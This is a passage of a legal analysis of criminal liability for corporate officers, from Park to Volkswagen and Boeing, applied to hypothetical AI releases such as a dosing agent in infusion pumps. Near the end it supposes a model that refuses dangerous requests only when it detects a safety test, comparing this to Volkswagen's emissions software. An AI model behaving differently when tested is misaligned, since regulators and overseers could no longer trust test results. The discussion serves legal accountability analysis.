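The *Model Penal Code* also contains the offence of reckless endangerment, which does not require anyone to be hurt. Pennsylvania's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, covers reckless conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious bodily injury. Section 120.20 of the New York Penal Law covers recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person.

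Because endangerment requires no injury, prosecutors do not have to prove what caused a death or that the defendant could foresee it, which was the main obstacle in *Warner-Lambert*. The prosecutors in that case could have argued that the managers committed endangerment on every shift when workers stood in a cloud of explosive dust. A defence lawyer would point out that the court found too little evidence for even a "lesser included offense", meaning a milder crime contained in the one charged. But the judges did not discuss endangerment, and their reasoning about what triggered the explosion does not obviously apply to it.

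An AI release that ends in a near miss could therefore be a crime. If an agent shut down the ventilators in a hospital ward but staff restarted them before anyone died, the prosecutor could charge only an offence such as endangerment. Prosecutors also use endangerment in fatal cases. The test driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona pleaded guilty to it.

Endangerment carries much lower penalties than homicide. New York's offence is a misdemeanor, and in the Film Recovery case the judge imposed 364 days in jail for each count of reckless conduct, compared with 25 years for murder. A conviction could still damage an executive's career.

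Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant was aware of the risk, and general knowledge that a product can kill may not be enough. New York's highest court threw out a manslaughter charge against a man who had sold heroin to a buyer who died. The evidence showed neither recklessness nor criminal negligence, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant Was Charged with Manslaughter Second*. By the same reasoning, releasing a useful AI model with known faults would not always be reckless.

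The risk must also be unjustifiable, and an AI developer can usually point to real benefits. But the prosecutor would argue that only the benefits lost by delaying release should count, because most of the model's benefits would still be available later. If the developer took a month to fix a known fault, society would lose a month of those benefits. That loss might be large for a medical system that saves lives and small for a slightly better chatbot. The developer would also argue that its testing matched that of its competitors, which would make a gross deviation from reasonable conduct harder to prove.

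Prosecutors may find it hardest to show who was in danger. The statutes refer to "another person", and successful prosecutions have usually involved a definite group, such as the 14 workers at Film Recovery. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, each facing a tiny risk, and the people those users might harm are even harder to identify. As with the English test, it is unclear whether a court would add up the small risks or consider each person's risk separately.

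Even a definite group does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors charged executives of Chicago Magnet Wire over the illnesses of 37 workers. The charges included reckless conduct, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Chicago Magnet Wire Corp*. The judge acquitted all five defendants and called them "careless housekeepers" (Los Angeles Times, *Workers' Toxic Exposure Ruled Unintentional; Bosses Acquitted*).

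### The infusion pumps in New York

If the two patients died in New York, the chief executive could face a manslaughter charge. The test results and the request for a delay would be evidence of awareness, but the cause of the fatal errors would also matter under *Warner-Lambert*. If the agent misplaced a decimal point in all three test errors and did the same with the two patients, the chief executive knew of the failure that killed them. If instead the hospital had installed new software that sent patients' weights in pounds, and the agent read them as kilograms, the defence would argue that the chief executive knew only that the agent sometimes made mistakes. *Warner-Lambert* would support that argument.

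If the chief executive never read the test report, criminally negligent homicide would fit better, because it punishes a failure to perceive the risk. The head of safety and the engineer might also be charged, since the Warner-Lambert grand jury indicted people in very similar jobs. The head of safety's request for a delay would considerably help the defence, because it is the opposite of disregarding a risk.

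Suppose instead that the nurses noticed both wrong doses and stopped the pumps in time. There would be no homicide, but the chief executive might still have committed endangerment by releasing the agent. The pumps' records would identify the two patients, which would solve one of the prosecutor's problems.

The nurses' vigilance creates another difficulty for the prosecution, because it reduces the risk that the chief executive took. If nurses catch nine out of ten dangerous errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 3 in 10,000 doses to 3 in 100,000. A patient who receives 20 doses then has about a 0.06 per cent chance of suffering an uncaught error. Among 1,000 such patients, the chance that at least one will suffer one is still about 45 per cent. The defence would emphasise the risk to each patient, and the prosecutor would emphasise the risk across all 1,000.

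The prosecutor's case would be stronger if the firm had told hospitals that nurses no longer needed to check the doses. The chief executive could not then rely on the nurses to keep the risk small, and would have exposed patients to nearly all of the agent's errors.

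## United States v. Park: officers convicted without proof that they knew

In the Lyme Bay and Warner-Lambert cases, prosecutors had to argue about what the defendants knew or should have foreseen. Under American food and drug law, prosecutors can win a conviction against a company's president without proving that the president knew of the violation or that anyone was hurt. The basic offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison.

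This liability comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which also covers medical devices. The Act prohibits shipping a product between states if it is adulterated (such as impure or kept in dirty conditions) or misbranded (wrongly or misleadingly labelled). "Any person" who does so is guilty, and the Act does not mention a state of mind for the basic offence. In 1943 the Supreme Court had to decide whether "any person" included the head of the company that shipped the product.

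### A drug wholesaler and a supermarket chain

Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them to other states. A jury could not agree on a verdict for the company, but it convicted Dotterweich on two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. He was fined $500 a count and given 60 days' probation. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought only the company could be guilty.

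In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the law punished companies alone, some would treat the fines as a licence fee for an illegal business. He admitted that the rule could be hard on someone who did not know anything was wrong, but said Congress had preferred to put the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about them rather than on a "wholly helpless" public. The offence covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment. Frankfurter refused to say which employees that meant and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

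Justice Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had proved Dotterweich knew of the shipments, let alone took part in them. He believed that guilt was personal and that a court should not convict an officer without such proof unless Congress had clearly authorized it.

John Park was much further from the violation than Dotterweich. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings beside bales of lime Jello, one of which a rodent had chewed. The FDA wrote to Park again. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

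Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He told the jury that he had asked the company's head of legal affairs about the second letter and learned that the vice-president for Baltimore was already dealing with it. He said he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. But he agreed that he was responsible for sanitation, among other things, and that the system for handling it "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

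### What the prosecutor has to prove

An appeal court overturned Park's conviction because the trial judge had not told jurors to look for "wrongful action" on his part. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975) and set out what is now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

The prosecutor must prove that a violation of the Act occurred, that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that the defendant failed to do so. Officers have a duty to look for violations and remedy them and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. The jury must find that the defendant had a "responsible relation" to the particular problem, in this case the state of the warehouse, and cannot convict him just for being president.

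A defendant can raise a defence of impossibility by arguing that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". The defendant must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did have the power. The majority accepted that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 shops, but this did not mean he was unable to keep rodents out of 16 warehouses.

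Lawyers still disagree about whether the Park doctrine imposes strict liability. The majority wrote that the doctrine implies "some measure of blameworthiness", and Justice Stewart, dissenting, read the majority's rule as a negligence standard. He agreed with that rule but thought the trial judge had never explained it to the jury. If Stewart read the rule correctly, an officer who took all reasonable care is not guilty, but on the stricter reading that officer is guilty unless preventing the violation was impossible.

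The FDA's first letter also mattered more than the formal rule suggests. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew about the Baltimore violations. But once he said he had relied on dependable subordinates, they could use the letter to show that the FDA had already warned him about another warehouse where most of the same people were in charge of sanitation.

### Public welfare offences and their limits

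The Supreme Court had explained in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) why legislatures create public welfare offences of this kind. Modern industry can injure many people through neglect, and the person in charge can usually prevent the harm with no more care than society may reasonably expect. The penalties are usually small, and a conviction does little damage to the offender's reputation.

Morissette himself won his case. He had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap, thinking the government had abandoned them. The Court held that taking government property was a form of theft, which had always required a guilty mind, and that Congress had not removed this requirement just by failing to mention it.

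*Staples v. United States* (1994) limited these offences further. Staples owned a rifle modified to fire automatically, and federal law made it a crime to possess an unregistered automatic weapon. He said he did not know about the modification. Prosecutors argued that anyone who owns something as dangerous as a gun should expect regulation. The Court replied that many Americans lawfully own guns, so owning one does not warn a person that they may be breaking the law. It also treated the ten-year maximum sentence as a reason to reject strict liability. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically.

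A law on AI would raise both issues. Many people use chatbots innocently, so chatbots resemble guns more than adulterated drugs. But Staples was a gun owner, and a court would probably expect more vigilance from the company that built the product. The length of the sentence might matter more. If Congress made releasing an unsafe model punishable by ten years in prison and said nothing about state of mind, a court would probably require proof that the defendant knew the model was unsafe.

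### Purdue and the DeCosters: convictions without knowledge

In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug by misrepresenting how addictive it was. Its president, its chief lawyer and its former medical chief pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible corporate officers, a charge that did not require prosecutors to prove that any of them knew about the false claims. They each received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, and together paid $34.5 million. The US health department later excluded all three from federal health programmes for years, which can end a career in the drug industry.

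Jack DeCoster and his son Peter went to jail after an estimated 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 from eating contaminated eggs. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and a manure pile that reached the rafters and had pushed a screen out of a door. The company's own tests of its barns and hens had detected salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but it had tested its eggs only once before July 2010.

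Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. Prosecutors accepted that they had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when it sold them. The judge still sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

The DeCosters appealed, arguing that imprisoning them for an offence without a guilty mind violated their constitutional right to due process. A coalition of business groups supported them with a brief which, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*, argued that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for such officers but had never approved prison. But one lower court had upheld a three-month prison sentence for the president of another egg company in 1943, and another had upheld nine months for an executive in 2011.

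In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' three-month sentences by two votes to one, and each judge wrote separately. Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were being punished for their own negligent failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' conduct. She considered the sentences relatively small penalties and said a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage their reputations. Judge Gruender agreed about the sentences but thought *Park* always requires negligence. Judge Beam, dissenting, called the conduct "almost wholly nonculpable" and pointed out that the rule requiring egg tests took effect only in July 2010.

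The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the lower court's decision stands. That decision supports prison for a negligent officer, but it does not settle whether a court could imprison a careful one. Murphy's point about reputation is also doubtful, because the Purdue executives' misdemeanour convictions harmed them far more than their sentences did.

### Magellan and Gree: convictions that required knowledge

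Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measure lead in blood. One of them, LeadCare II, was used for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017. When laboratories used the devices on blood drawn from a vein, a malfunction could make the reading too low, so a child with lead poisoning might appear healthy. Executives hid the problem and later misled customers and the FDA about when they discovered it and how often it occurred.

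Magellan Diagnostics had to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*. Three executives pleaded guilty in March 2025. The department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* lists their sentences. Amy Winslow, the former chief executive, received a year of home detention, and the former chief operating officer received nine months. The former head of quality and regulatory affairs received a year's probation, half of it in home detention, for making false statements.

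This was a case under the *Park* doctrine only in a loose sense, although the former FDA lawyer Steven Johnson presents it as one in *United States v. Winslow*. *Park* would have supported only misdemeanours, but the two most senior executives pleaded guilty to felony misbranding, which for a first offender requires an intent to defraud or mislead. The judge ordered a hearing on whether the pleas were adequate and whether to sentence the executives on that basis.

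The case of Simon Chu and Charley Loh did not involve the doctrine. They were executives and part-owners of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese affiliate. By September 2012 they had received reports that the dehumidifiers could catch fire. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report such dangers immediately, but they waited at least six months and kept selling the machines. Recall notices later linked the affiliate's dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

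In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report the defect and of conspiring to defraud the regulator, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They were the first executives prosecuted for breaking this reporting rule, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*. An individual commits the offence only by "knowingly and willfully" authorising, ordering or performing the violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). Prosecutors asked for ten years and the defendants asked for probation. The judge called probation "unacceptable" and sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Both have appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

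| Defendants | Did the offence require knowledge or intent? | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dotterweich | No | $1,500 fine, 60 days' probation |
| Park | No | $250 fine |
| Three Purdue executives | No | Probation, community service, $34.5 million in total |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster | No | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
| Three Magellan executives | Yes | Home detention of six months to a year, with fines |
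| Chu and Loh (Gree) | Yes | 38 and 40 months in prison, with small fines |

Only the Gree executives, whose offence required knowledge, received years in prison. But the sentences do not closely match the defendants' states of mind. The DeCosters went to jail over eggs that they did not know were contaminated, while Winslow, who knew about the faulty tests, stayed at home instead of going to jail. Food executives convicted of deliberate wrongdoing have received far longer terms.

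### Whether it is fair

The main objection is still Murphy's from 1943, that the state should not brand people as criminals for something they neither did nor knew about. The objection is stronger because "responsible share" is vague, so an officer cannot tell in advance how much supervision is enough. Frankfurter answered that people must trust the good sense of prosecutors, but that will not reassure an officer facing a prosecutor with poor judgment.

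Defenders of the Park rule reply that it punishes officers for their own failures. Officers accept their posts voluntarily and can order an inspection, while a customer can't check an egg for salmonella. Defenders add that requiring proof of knowledge would reward executives who avoid bad news.

This reply is convincing for the DeCosters, who had years of positive tests, and fairly convincing for Park, who had a letter about another warehouse. It is less convincing for Dotterweich, because the Supreme Court's opinion does not identify any warning that he ignored. Requiring negligence, as Gruender did, would answer most of the objection while still allowing executives to be convicted if they did not know of a violation because they had failed to look.

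### The 2025 executive order

President Trump sided with the objectors in an order of 9 May 2025, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (White House, 2025). The order makes it federal policy to disfavour criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offences. Under the order, prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, and agencies should consider civil penalties for the rest. It also gave agencies a year to list every regulation that carries a criminal penalty, with the state of mind it requires.

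The order does not repeal *Park* or give defendants any enforceable right. It defines a "criminal regulatory offense" as a federal regulation with a criminal penalty, but the ban on shipping adulterated products is in an Act of Congress. A prosecutor could therefore argue that much of the order does not apply to that ban. Lawyers for drug and device companies still expect the order to matter. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) suggests that it may be particularly significant for the misdemeanour. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* says that the FDA may have to justify any further use of strict liability or start requiring proof of intent.

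The agencies have since produced their lists. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice sent them guidance on which offences to count. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, identified 26. The Environmental Protection Agency published its own list on 8 May 2026, as Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* reported.

Prosecutors have continued to take cases through to sentencing when they could show knowledge. Judges sentenced the defendants in the Gree and Magellan cases after the order. In April 2026 Royal Sovereign received an $8 million fine for wilfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). An executive who did not know of a violation is probably safer than before, but prosecutors generally have five years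 to bring a federal charge, so a later administration could prosecute conduct that this one ignores.

### The infusion pumps and the chatbot

The doctrine applies to the pump firm, whose agent is part of a medical device, but only if the firm violated the Act. Two deaths alone are not a violation. If the FDA had seen the 3 errors in 10,000 and authorised the agent with a suitable warning, the firm might have complied with the Act. It would have violated the Act if it had released the agent without the required authorisation or told hospitals that the agent made no dangerous errors. Device makers must also report deaths that their products may have caused, and a device is misbranded if its maker does not.

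If there was a violation, the chief executive would be at serious risk of conviction. They made the decision to release, so they clearly had the power to prevent the violation. Leaving the test report unopened would be no defence under *Park*, because officers have a duty to find out, though it might help in England after *Rose*. The prosecutor would not need to prove what caused the fatal doses, or that the nurse could not have caught them.

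The head of safety could claim to have been powerless to prevent the release because the chief executive overruled the request for a delay. That would be a good defence to a charge about the release, but a poor one to a charge of failing to report the first death if reporting it was also the head of safety's responsibility. The engineer probably had no authority over either decision. But the doctrine is not confined to top executives, so liability could depend as much on a person's assigned duties as on their rank.

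A general-purpose chatbot is different because software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A parent who asks a chatbot for a child's dose does not make it a medical device, even if the answer is ten times too high. If the company had advertised the chatbot as a dose calculator, the FDA could argue that it was a medical device.

### What an AI statute would have to say

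Congress could extend the doctrine to other AI systems by creating an offence for which officers could be held responsible. The hardest part would be defining the violation. Acme could keep rodents out of a warehouse, but no developer can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never give a dangerous answer. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer per million replies and writes ten million replies a day. If each dangerous answer were a violation, the company would commit about ten crimes a day, and its officers would all argue in their defence that preventing them was impossible.

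It would make more sense to prohibit conduct an officer can control, such as releasing a model without specified tests or failing to report a serious defect. The law used against the Gree executives is a possible model. It requires a company to report immediately when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is dangerous, and the regulator interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure normally has ten working days to investigate.

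However, a law that required only testing and reporting would not cover a chief executive who ran every test, disclosed terrible results and released the model anyway. To cover that case, the statute would need to set a limit on acceptable results. For dosing software, a regulator could base the limit on how often nurses make mistakes. Choosing a limit for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is much harder because there is no comparable human job.

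The statute should also name the people it covers. The Clean Water Act expressly includes "any responsible corporate officer", which avoids Murphy's complaint that Congress had never mentioned officers. Finally, the statute should state whether the offence requires knowledge. After *Staples*, the safest design would be a misdemeanour for officers who negligently fail to prevent a violation and a felony, with longer sentences, for those who knew about it.

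### Section 37: consent, connivance or neglect

Britain's closest equivalent for workplace safety is section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, one of the British provisions on consent and connivance that also cover neglect. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, twice that for the American misdemeanour.

Prosecutors must prove more than that the officer had the power to prevent the offence. Neglect, unlike consent and connivance, does not involve knowledge. The Court of Appeal held in *R v P Ltd* (2007) that an officer who did not know the facts can still be guilty if the circumstances should have prompted them to ask. That is close to the negligence reading of *Park*, and the DeCosters would probably have been guilty under either rule.

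The British Act differs more in what the company must have done wrong. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses, as far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing people outside the firm to health or safety risks. The prosecution need not prove that anyone was injured, and the company must show that it could not reasonably have done more. The pump firm could therefore commit an offence even if it had followed every rule on medical devices.

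Section 3 is not limited to particular products, so a prosecutor could try to use it against a chatbot developer that operates in Britain. The developer would argue that Parliament was thinking of factories and building sites, and that a user's decision to follow bad advice is not a risk created by how the company runs its business. A prosecutor would have a better chance if staff had reported that the chatbot was recommending dangerous doses to parents and a director had left it running without asking how often this happened.

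## Peanut Corporation, Massey Energy and Volkswagen: executives and engineers who were imprisoned

The DeCosters each received three months in prison for selling eggs that they did not know were contaminated. Stewart Parnell, who sold contaminated peanut products, received 28 years, the longest sentence in any American food safety case, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Prosecutors could prove that Parnell knew about the contamination and had lied to his customers.

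### Peanut Corporation: certificates for untested paste

Parnell owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose plant in Blakely, Georgia, supplied food manufacturers. Many of them required a certificate of analysis with each batch, stating that it had tested negative for bacteria.

The Eleventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018) explains how the company got round this requirement. When a lot tested positive for salmonella, staff retested it on Parnell's instructions until they got a negative result. They shipped some lots before the results arrived and others after a confirmed positive. In September 2007, they began labelling samples of paste for Kellogg's, a major customer, with the numbers of lots they had not yet shipped, so each new lot left with a certificate based on paste from an earlier one. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60 per cent of the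 paste lots for Kellogg's had no bacterial test.

The outbreak that followed caused more than 700 reported illnesses and nine deaths. Prosecutors charged no one with causing the deaths and agreed not to mention them at the trial, though the jury did hear that 714 people had fallen ill. Michael Moore, the local US attorney, told Claims Journal (2014) that he wanted jurors to concentrate on the defendants' conduct and not on every victim's medical history. Because the main charges were fraud and selling mislabelled or contaminated food, prosecutors did not have to prove that a particular jar had killed a particular person.

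Prosecutors had to prove what Parnell knew, and his emails helped them. When an employee asked about an order that nobody had tested for salmonella, he replied "just ship it" and added that he could not afford to lose another customer, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. A month later he answered a similar question with only "SHIP". His lawyer told the jury that Parnell would never knowingly have sold unsafe food, since he took the company's products home to his family, according to KSL's *Salmonella-tainted peanuts case in hands of jury*. The defence also said that two plant managers had run the scheme without his knowledge, but both had pleaded guilty and testified against him.

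The jury convicted Parnell on 67 of 68 counts. According to *Stewart Parnell v. United States of America* (Carnes, 2025), jurors acquitted his brother Michael, a broker who handled the Kellogg's account, on 12 counts of shipping adulterated food but convicted him on 31 others, including fraud and shipping misbranded food. Michael was sentenced to 20 years in prison even though he was not convicted of selling contaminated peanuts.

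The danger mattered much more at sentencing, when the judge found that the brothers should have known they were creating a reckless risk of death or serious injury. Financial losses also mattered a great deal, because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for frauds that cause larger losses, and the judge attributed $144.5 million of losses to Stewart. Prosecutors had to show only that these losses were more likely than not, a lower standard than for guilt. The brothers lost another appeal in August 2025, and Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (2025) gives their release dates as 2038 for Stewart and 2031 for Michael.

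### Massey Energy: "cheaper to break the safety laws"

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. According to Insurance Journal (2017), four investigations found that a spark from worn cutting equipment had ignited coal dust, but Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, blamed natural gas. A dispute about the cause of an explosion had defeated the prosecution in *Warner-Lambert*, but it hardly mattered in this case because prosecutors did not charge Blankenship with causing the disaster. They charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules, deceiving the regulator and lying to investors.

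There was strong evidence that Blankenship knew of the violations. Inspectors found 549 at the mine in 2009, many involving poor ventilation or a build-up of combustible material, and he received daily reports of them. Wynn (2017) recounts in *United States v. Blankenship* that he told the manager in charge of the mine that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". He also told supervisors to "run coal" and not to build ventilation structures.

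Blankenship recorded some of his own conversations. In one, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, he said that a safety official's written warning would be a "terrible" document to have to disclose in a lawsuit if the company had a fatal accident. That remark made it very hard to argue that he had not understood the warning.

Jurors convicted Blankenship only of conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards. They acquitted him of the charges that could have led to a long sentence, which were conspiring to defraud the regulator, making false statements about safety to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and securities fraud. The conspiracy was a misdemeanour, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. David Hughart, the president of a Massey division, had pleaded guilty to conspiring to thwart mine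 inspectors as well as to break safety rules, and received 42 months.

On appeal, Blankenship argued that "wilfully" required proof that he knew his conduct was illegal. The appeal court held that reckless disregard for the safety rules was enough, and that jurors could infer it from violations that continued after repeated warnings. Coal industry associations objected that some violations are unavoidable in mining and that executives have to balance safety against production. Judge Wynn replied that Congress had created the offence for operators who found it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. He compared Blankenship to a motorist who drives knowing that the brakes do not work, and who can be guilty without wanting to hurt anyone.

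The associations also warned that executives would supervise safety less closely if what they knew could be used to convict them. Wynn answered that an executive who closes his eyes to the rules is reckless too. His answer is more convincing for mines, where government inspectors recorded the violations regardless of what Blankenship wanted, than for AI, where developers do much of their own testing.

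The conviction also survived a later challenge. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), the Fourth Circuit found that prosecutors had improperly withheld documents, including some that showed hostility to Blankenship among the regulator's staff, but concluded that the documents would probably not have changed the verdict.

### Volkswagen: software that recognised a test

Volkswagen sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. As in the peanut case, the test results were real but did not apply to the product that customers were using.

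James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped develop the software after he and his colleagues realised their engine could not meet American emissions limits in the way the company wanted. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors, who recommended three years in prison. In August 2017 the judge sentenced him to 40 months and said he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives.

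Oliver Schmidt had managed Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan. He did not design the software, but in the summer of 2015 he helped mislead regulators about why the cars polluted more on the road than in tests. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison, the most his plea agreement allowed. Prosecutors convicted both men without having to show that the fumes had injured anyone.

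In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four more former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive when the scandal broke, has not been convicted. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 and stopped within weeks after he had an accident at home. In 2025 the court paused the proceedings because of his health. He denies the charges. Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, admitted in 2023 that he committed fraud by allowing sales to continue after the scandal broke, and received a suspended sentence.

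### Engineers under orders

An order from a manager is not a defence for an engineer who knows that carrying it out is a crime. The defence of duress usually requires a threat of death or serious injury, and the threat of losing a job is not enough. But an engineer may lack the intent that the crime requires if the manager hid the order's purpose. For example, a Volkswagen engineer who wrote part of the engine software without knowing what it was for would not have intended to deceive anyone.

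Samuel Lightsey, one of the two plant managers at Peanut Corporation, knew the company was sending false certificates. When he called Michael Parnell about them, Parnell told him not to worry because the company had been sending them since before Lightsey arrived. Lightsey testified that he stayed because he needed a job and thought he could fix the problems, according to Food Safety News' *Ex-PCA Plant Manager Testifies Against His Former Associates* (2014). He pleaded guilty to seven felonies.

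The order hurt Parnell more than it helped Lightsey. The Eleventh Circuit treated Lightsey's obedience as evidence that Parnell had managed him, which justified a tougher sentence for Parnell. Pleading guilty and testifying on nine days of the trial did help Lightsey, who received three years in prison. Daniel Kilgore, the other plant manager, testified on five days and received six years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company Officials Sentenced to Prison for Their Roles in Salmonella-Tainted*.

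Mary Wilkerson, the quality assurance manager, was sentenced to five years in prison, two more than Lightsey, although she was junior to him and the jury convicted her only of obstruction. She had told a government inspector that she knew of no other positive tests in 2008, but in an email that June she had written that the plant had a problem with salmonella "at least every other week if not every week". The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that the charge rested on a single question and answer. An employee can therefore be imprisoned for lying about a company's product even if she has no say in what the company sells.

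Schmidt's defence was closer to saying that he had followed orders: he told the judge that managers and a company lawyer had approved the talking points he used with a Californian regulator. The judge thought Schmidt had seen the cover-up as a chance to impress his superiors. Schmidt could hardly claim that he had no choice, because another Volkswagen employee received similar instructions that summer but ignored them and told the Californian regulators how the cars behaved.

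### Records that could convict people at an AI company

Prosecutors in these cases proved deceit or deliberate rule-breaking, and did not have to prove that selling the product was itself an unjustifiable risk. Deceit is often easier to prove than unjustifiable risk, because a prosecutor can compare what people wrote to each other with what they told customers or regulators. The need to prove deceit or rule-breaking also helps explain why punishment has not closely followed the number of deaths. Blankenship served a year after 29 deaths, and no Boeing executive has been convicted over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

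An AI developer's test results could play the same role as Peanut Corporation's laboratory reports. Suppose the pump firm had tested its dosing agent in runs of 1,000 doses, repeating the test until a run had no dangerous errors. If the true rate were 3 dangerous errors in 10,000 doses, the firm would have a 98 per cent chance of getting a clean run within three attempts. If it then told hospitals only about the clean run, its statement would be literally true but seriously misleading. Complete test logs would reveal the discarded runs.

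An AI developer could also do something close to the Kellogg's scheme by testing one version of a model, training it further, and publishing the old results as if they described the released version. Relying on tests of an earlier version is not fraudulent if the developer discloses it. The evidence of deceit would be a version history that contradicted the published report, together with messages showing that the people who approved the report knew about the discrepancy.

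The comparison with Volkswagen depends on how the model came to behave differently in safety tests. If engineers trained it to refuse dangerous requests only when it detected a test, their position would be much like Liang's. If the model learned to do this without anyone intending it, building it would not have been deceitful. But staff who discovered the problem and still told a regulator that the tests were reliable would be more like Schmidt.

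Release approvals could show who made a decision and what information they had. An approval with the test report attached is much better evidence than one that mentions only a launch date. Internal warnings can also show what an executive knew. Bill Ross, a Massey manager, testified that he had warned Blankenship that the company risked a fatal accident if it kept ignoring or defrauding inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Massey Energy CEO Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. The pump firm's head of safety could give similar testimony.

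Such records can also protect people. If the engineer's report stated all 3 errors and a manager deleted that information before sending the report to hospitals, the earlier draft would help to clear the engineer. But an engineer who deleted it on the manager's orders, knowing that hospitals would rely on the report, would be in Lightsey's position. Destroying the drafts once an investigation was expected could be a separate crime.

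Fraud charges would be harder to bring over a free chatbot, because federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and a user who pays nothing may have lost neither. Prosecutors would probably have to find a paying customer or an investor whom the company had deceived. A charge like Blankenship's would require a binding safety rule that the developer had violated.

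## Boeing 737 MAX: 346 deaths and no executive convicted

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. American prosecutors treated the case as fraud, as they had the case of Peanut Corporation's contaminated paste. They charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

### What MCAS did and whom Boeing told

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines, which made the nose pitch up during a sharp, high-speed turn. Passengers would never normally experience this turn, but regulators use it as a test. Boeing corrected the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilot.

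Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assessed the aircraft. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other decided how much training pilots needed to switch to it from the previous 737. Boeing wanted the training group to require only "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing estimated that the alternative, training in a full-flight simulator, would cost $243.6 million.

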